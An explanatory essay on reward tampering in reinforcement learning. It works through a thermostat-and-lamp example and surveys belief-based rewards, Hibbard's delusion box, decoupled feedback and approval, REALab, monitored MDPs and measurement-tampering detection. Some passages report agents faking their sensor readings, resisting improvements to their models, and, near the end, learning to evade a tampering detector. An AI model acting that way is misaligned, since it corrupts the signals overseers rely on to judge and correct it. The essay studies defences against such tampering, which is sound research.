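Suppose a thermostat assigns a 70% probability to the room being at 20 degrees and 30% to it being at 15. The mean is 18.5, the variance is 5.25, and the expected cost is $2.25 + 5.25 = 7.5$. A controller can ignore the variance term and act on the mean alone if its actions cannot change the variance. But a controller that can block its own sensor or make it give false readings can change the variance, so its designers have to keep the term in the cost.

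### Expected reward over a belief state

The same idea works for any reward. Let $b_t(s)$ be the probability that the controller gives to state $s$ after everything it has sensed and done, which is its belief state. The reward is then

$$\bar R(b_t) = \sum_s b_t(s)\,R(s).$$

Suppose a warm room earns 10 points and a cold one earns nothing. The reading is 20 degrees, and the controller assigns a probability of 0.3 to the lamp having caused it. The expected reward is $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$, whereas a reward computed from the reading would be 10. If the controller switched on the lamp itself while the room was cold, it can attribute the reading to the lamp, so the probability of a warm room and the expected reward are both zero. With the penalties from the earlier example, the lamp scores −1 and the radiator 5, as they do when someone scores the room itself.

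This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Before it takes an action $a$, the controller can work out the reward it should expect afterwards, averaged over all the readings it might get:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\bar R(b_{t+1}) \mid b_t, a] = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid b_t, a)\,R(s').$$

The right-hand side does not include the sensor reading. Some readings would raise the controller's estimated probability that the room is warm, and others would lower it, but these changes average to zero when weighted by the probabilities of the readings. An action that affects only the sensor therefore leaves the expected reward unchanged, apart from any penalty for the action, so the controller can increase its expected reward only by changing the room.

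The controller also has a reason to look for better evidence. Suppose a second thermometer, out of the lamp's reach, correctly reports whether the room is warm or cold 95% of the time. Without it, the controller does best by doing nothing, which has an expected reward of 7 points, while running the radiator guarantees only $10 - 5 = 5$. The second thermometer will report a cold room with a probability of 0.32. After a cold report, the chance that the room is warm is about 11%, so the controller runs the radiator. After a warm report, the chance is about 98%, so it does nothing. Using the second thermometer raises the expected reward to 8.25 points, so the controller would give up as much as 1.25 points to consult it.

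The cancellation requires the reward to be an average over the belief. Suppose designers instead gave the full 10 points whenever the probability of a warm room was above 60%. At 70%, the controller would already have its 10 points, and checking whether the lamp was on would carry a 30% risk of losing them, so it would do better not to check. With a threshold of 90%, it would do better to check, because that would give it a 70% chance of all 10 points, while without checking it could get only the 5 points from running the radiator. Everitt and colleagues see a use for this in their 2021 work on reward tampering. An agent rewarded only when it is clear that the task is complete has a reason to make that clear.

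### What the estimator has to get right

All this assumes that the estimator models the lamp's effect correctly. If it modeled the lamp as warming the room, the lamp would earn 9 points, and the controller would again leave the lamp on and the room cold.

An estimator could easily learn this mistake. If someone switches the lamp on and leaves it on, "the lamp warms the room" and "the lamp warms the sensor" both predict a reading of 20. Their predictions differ once the lamp goes off, since a sensor may cool in a minute and a room may take an hour. Designers therefore have to include lamps going on and off, or readings from a second thermometer, in the estimator's training data. They also have to consider what else could affect the sensor.

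The other danger is training the estimator to increase the controller's reward. If the updates that raise the reward also change the estimator's weights, the easiest way to raise it is to make the estimator output a warm room temperature regardless of the sensor reading. The reward would then rise to 10 points without the controller using the lamp or the radiator. Designers therefore have to train the estimator only to predict observations and prevent the reward's updates from changing its weights.

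Even then, the estimator learns about the room only as far as the room affects what it may later observe. Everitt and colleagues point out that a belief state cannot contain more information than the actions and observations it summarises. Training an estimator to predict observations does not reward it for tracking task progress that no possible observation would reveal.

### Model-based utility functions

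Bill Hibbard proposed this kind of objective as an answer to the delusion box, the device with which Ring and Orseau's imaginary agents could rewrite their own observations. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, has the agent first infer a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then computes utility from the model's internal states $z$:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

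Hibbard's main example is an environment with three yes-or-no variables, which follow a fixed pattern except for a 1% chance at each step that one of them flips. The agent can see two of the variables and earns 1 point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also use a delusion box to set both of its observations to any values. Hibbard proves that an agent that has learned the right model of this environment will not use the box.

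His equations show how much accuracy the agent would lose by blinding itself. The hidden variable always equals the value one of the visible variables had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps looking never guesses wrong. If it blinds itself for one step, its next guess is right 99% of the time. After 100 blind steps, the chance flips have built up and it is right only about 66% of the time.

Hibbard acknowledges that in a world without chance flips, an agent with the right model would no longer need to observe its environment. Using the box would then make the agent no better or worse off.

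It is harder to write the utility function before the model exists. In the example, Hibbard defines the goal in terms of "the environment variable that is not observed", which works because the learned model contains exactly one such variable. For a real agent, he imagines a goal such as John Smith being healthy, where the agent would have to find both John Smith and his health in whatever model it learned. Hibbard leaves this matching to recognition algorithms and accepts that the agent may fail if nothing matches. Wentworth's pointers problem is about the same step. Hibbard says that he argues from examples and has no proof for a broad class of agents.

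*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the method needs an accurate model, but argues that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways first, such as by mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a fair answer for large errors, but a controller whose model is wrong only in predicting that lamps warm rooms could run a building well for years, until someone gave it control of a lamp.

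### Reading the agent's beliefs

In a neural network, a belief state is a list of unlabelled numbers, so a reward function based on it must match the network's encoding. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one model encodes 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another encodes the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). If further training turned the first model into the second, an unchanged reward function would reward the opposite behaviour.

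Everitt and colleagues use their causal diagrams to show that an agent that foresees such a change may have a reason to preserve its present model, which could include blocking improvements. Their alternative is an agent that plans as if its present model would stay in use. This agent has no reason to influence later versions of the model, provided the reward function is fixed and the model is private, meaning that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

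They conclude that belief-based rewards solve reward-input tampering only if the reward function can accurately infer from the belief state whether the task is complete. Otherwise, the agent may seek out belief states from which the reward function produces incorrect inferences. The method works in their grid of rocks and diamonds because the agent's view starts out clear and a fifth fake picture clears it again. To predict what it will see once its view clears, the agent has to remember where the real diamond is.

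Belief-based rewards thus require the controller's belief to match the room, even when the controller interferes with the sensor, and the reward function to read that belief correctly. These two requirements replace the assumption that the sensor reading matches the room.

### Reports from other states

An estimator has trouble detecting a false reward when all its evidence about a state comes from that state. A household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, for example, gets information about showering only while it is in the shower, so nothing contradicts the false reward. In their 2017 work on corrupted rewards, Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about a state from other states. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is a good idea.

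Suppose at most $q$ states corrupt the reports that the agent receives there. Let $\mathcal{S}^{\text{obs}}_{s'}$ be the set of states from which it can get a report on state $s'$. The agent can learn the true reward of $s'$ if at least one of these states is known to be safe, or if

$$|\mathcal{S}^{\text{obs}}_{s'}| > 2q.$$

The second condition works like a majority vote. If up to two states may be corrupt and the agent receives reports on the shower from five states, at least three reports are true, and true reports agree. With four reports, two could be false and the vote could be tied. When every state meets one of the two conditions, the agent can learn the whole reward function in a finite expected time, and its average regret per step falls to zero. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state reports only on itself, so the conditions hold only if every state is safe or $q$ is zero.

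If at most one state can be corrupt, matching reports from two different states must be true, because both states would have to be corrupt for the reports to be false. A third report is needed only when the first two disagree.

The theorem assumes that designers know $q$, and a shared cause can make $q$ large. Five thermometers from one faulty batch may all read high, and five reports sent through one computer may all be false if the agent controls that computer. In the proof, the agent also explores at random until it has received every report, which could take far too long in a large environment. Decoupled feedback replaces the assumption that each state reports its own value accurately, but it still requires a state known to be safe or a trustworthy limit on how many states are corrupt.

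How easily an agent can meet the conditions depends on where its evidence comes from. Everitt and colleagues think that stories about good and bad outcomes could meet them, because an agent can hear a story almost anywhere and stories can describe almost any state. Careful human evaluations could also work if the agent receives them somewhere safe, such as the laboratory. Watching a person's actions provides weaker evidence, since their choices mostly reveal the value of states a few steps away. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which an agent misperceives a person's actions in one state, concludes that the person likes being there, and stays in the wrong place permanently.

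If no second source is available, an agent can still limit the damage by optimising less. Everitt and colleagues describe a "quantilising" agent, which visits every state and then stays in one chosen at random from those with high observed rewards. If high rewards are plentiful and at most 0.1% of the states are corrupt, its regret is at most about 0.06 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents that chose the state with the highest observed reward could have a regret close to 1 under similar conditions.

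### Separating the action from the question

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a practical training method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. A supervisor gives each possible action an approval score that already accounts for the action's long-term consequences. At every step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out the first and asks the supervisor to score the second. The update then makes the second action more or less likely, depending on the score the agent receives.

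Suppose the supervisor gives the radiator an approval score of 5 and the lamp −1, and using the lamp adds 10 to the score the agent then receives.

| Action taken | Query | Score received |
|---|---|---|
| Radiator | Radiator | 5 |
| Radiator | Lamp | −1 |
| Lamp | Radiator | 15 |
| Lamp | Lamp | 9 |

An ordinary agent always asks about the action it takes, so it sees only the first and last rows and learns to prefer the lamp, which scores 9 to the radiator's 5. An agent that chooses its query and its action independently, picking each option half the time, sees all four rows equally often. Its queries about the radiator average 10 and those about the lamp average 4. The lamp raises both averages by 5, so the radiator keeps its 6-point lead.

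Uesato and colleagues prove this for any corruption that adds the same amount to the score whatever the query was. Write $\delta(s,k)$ for the true approval of query $k$ and $c$ for the amount added. Because the agent draws its action independently of the query, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] \;+\; \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\,[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)],$$

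and the last factor is zero for any policy, because the probabilities of the actions always add up to one. The corruption adds noise to the training but does not change its average direction.

They consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. A lamp might raise the score only for questions about lamps. If the agent uses the lamp with probability $p$, its queries about the lamp score $-1 + 10p$ on average, while those about the radiator still score 5. Training still favours the radiator while $p$ is below 0.6. This fits a conjecture by Uesato and colleagues that the method may still work despite such corruption if the agent rarely takes the actions that cause it. If the agent already had a strong habit of using the lamp, training would reinforce that habit.

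Uesato and colleagues tested the method in *REALab* (2020), a simulated 3D world in which the distance between two blocks encodes the score. The agent can push or throw these blocks. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent observed ever differed from the true score by more than 10.

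| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent trained on true rewards had no reason to tamper, so its 6% probably comes from bumping into the blocks.

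Much of the improvement came from approval alone. An agent that optimizes only for the present step gains nothing by walking across the room to the blocks, and the approval agents tampered when they encountered blocks on their way to the apples. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by half or more.

The supervisor in these experiments was unrealistically good, because the approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards. A person might find it harder to judge an action that the agent never took. Uesato and colleagues also did only two training runs for most agents. *REALab* acknowledges that its blocks play less part in its tasks than people's feedback does in real life, which makes tampering less likely in those tasks. With decoupled approval, the score need not be accurate after the agent has interfered with it, but the supervisor must still be accurate and the interference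 must not depend on the question.

### Rewards that exist when nobody is measuring

Accurate instruments are often expensive, so a designer may have one only some of the time. In 2024 Parisi and colleagues introduced the monitored Markov decision process for this situation. A monitor with its own states and rewards shows the agent either the true reward or nothing. The agent's task is to maximise the true reward plus the monitor's reward, including true rewards it never sees, such as those earned while a supervisor is out of the room.

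Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, illustrate the difference with a simulated robot that waters eight plants. Watering a dry plant earns 1 point, and overwatering loses 1. The robot can ask to see its reward, which costs 0.2 points. It should therefore ask until it knows how to water, and then stop. They compared three ways of handling the missing rewards:

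- One agent treated an unobserved reward as zero. Watering a plant then seemed to be worth 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without, so it kept asking for ever.
- Another agent ignored the steps without an observed reward. It learned to ask whenever it watered a plant.
- The third agent learned to predict the reward from the state and trained on its predictions. It soon stopped asking and kept watering correctly.

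The first agent shows how ordinary training leads an agent to behave when the instrument is missing. The third agent's designers built in the assumption that the reward is still there.

Parisi and colleagues proved that learning such a reward model leads to the best policy if four conditions hold. The states and actions must be countable, the agent must be able to visit every combination of environment and monitor states repeatedly, every reward must have some probability of being observed, and the monitor must be truthful. If some rewards can never be observed, the problem is in general "unsolvable", because the agent cannot determine whether its policy is the best.

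Exploring is harder than usual in such problems. A common approach is to assume that anything unknown has a high value and to correct that estimate with experience. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) explains why this fails, using the example of a room with a small coin nearby, a large coin further away, and a button that turns the monitor on but carries a penalty. An optimistic agent values the two coins equally and takes the nearer one. Because the monitor is off, it never learns that it chose the worse coin. To find out, it would first have to press the button, which gives no reward.

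The algorithm in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* therefore alternates between episodes in which it looks for rewards it has never observed and episodes in which it assumes the worst about those rewards and earns as much as it can. With high probability, it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case policy in all but a limited number of steps. The limit grows in proportion to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest probability with which the monitor reveals any observable reward. The limit is 20 times as high for a monitor that works 5% of the time as for one that always works. The algorithm clearly beat the previous best method in 43 of 48 test problems and matched it in the other five. In one problem, telling the algorithm in advance how the monitor worked cut the steps it needed by about 30%.

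Assuming the worst about unmonitored states is safe, but wasteful if most of them are ordinary. Mohammedalamen and Bowling let a neural network generalise from plants that the monitor covers to plants that it does not, and found near-optimal behaviour in some problems that are formally unsolvable. This is consistent with the theory, because the network adds the assumption that similar situations have similar rewards. Where this assumption was false, the agents extrapolated wrongly and behaved badly.

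Their remedy is to train several reward models and plan using the average of the lowest predictions. Suppose five models predict that watering an unfamiliar plant will earn 1, 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and −1. An agent that uses the average of all five, 0.24, waters the plant, while one that uses the average of the two lowest, −0.75, leaves it alone. This protects the plant only if the models' predictions differ, and models trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

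Monitoring solves only part of the thermostat's problem. The controller could learn from an inspector who visits now and then with a good thermometer. But in these models the agent always sees the state and only the reward is hidden, whereas the thermostat beside the lamp doesn't know the state of the room. Monitored processes don't assume that an accurate measurement is always available, but they still need a truthful monitor and accurate readings of the state. Where the monitor never reaches, they also need either pessimism or a correct guess about which states are alike.

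### Detecting tampered measurements

Adding more sensors doesn't help much if the same interference can affect all of them. Suppose three sensors monitor the diamond in the vault, and each independently misses an ordinary theft 1% of the time. One plan in 100 leads to an ordinary theft, and one in 1,000 leads to a theft in which the thief tampers with all the sensors. An ordinary theft gets past all three sensors under one plan in 100 million, so practically every undetected theft involves tampering. A fourth sensor that the thief could also tamper with would catch none of these. The designers need a way to tell real success from tampering when every sensor indicates success.

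*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) turns this into a test for language models. It provides four text-based datasets where each example has several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. A detector is given a model that predicts the measurements well. When all of an example's measurements are positive, the detector must determine whether the outcome really occurred. The paper's techniques beat simple baselines on most datasets but left considerable room for improvement.

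With such a detector, we no longer have to assume that sensors are right when they agree. Instead, the predicting model must represent real and faked successes differently, in a way that the detector can pick up. Trying to extract information from the vault's predictor relies on the same hope, and the objection that a reporter may only simulate a human judge applies here too.

A detector that works on a fixed set of examples may still fail once an agent trains against it. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering in *REALab*, and it caught every episode in which an ordinary agent, new to the network, tampered. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for detected tampering, and ended the episode whenever the network assigned tampering a probability above 50%. The new agent eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. It tampered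 in 84% of episodes, and in 46% the tampering went undetected.

By contrast, adding the same detector to the agent that trained on true rewards cut its tampering from 6% to 2%. Evading the detector did not increase that agent's reward, so training did not reinforce evasion. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend combining detection with methods such as decoupled approval, which do not reward tampering that the detector misses. They also suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a trained agent, although an agent that had learned to evade that detector would pass the check.

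For researchers who want to study tampering directly, the 2023 benchmark paper recommends building better benchmarks. It also recommends training a policy and measuring success more directly. The *REALab* result is a good reason to do this, because a fixed dataset contains no agent looking for a way around the detector.
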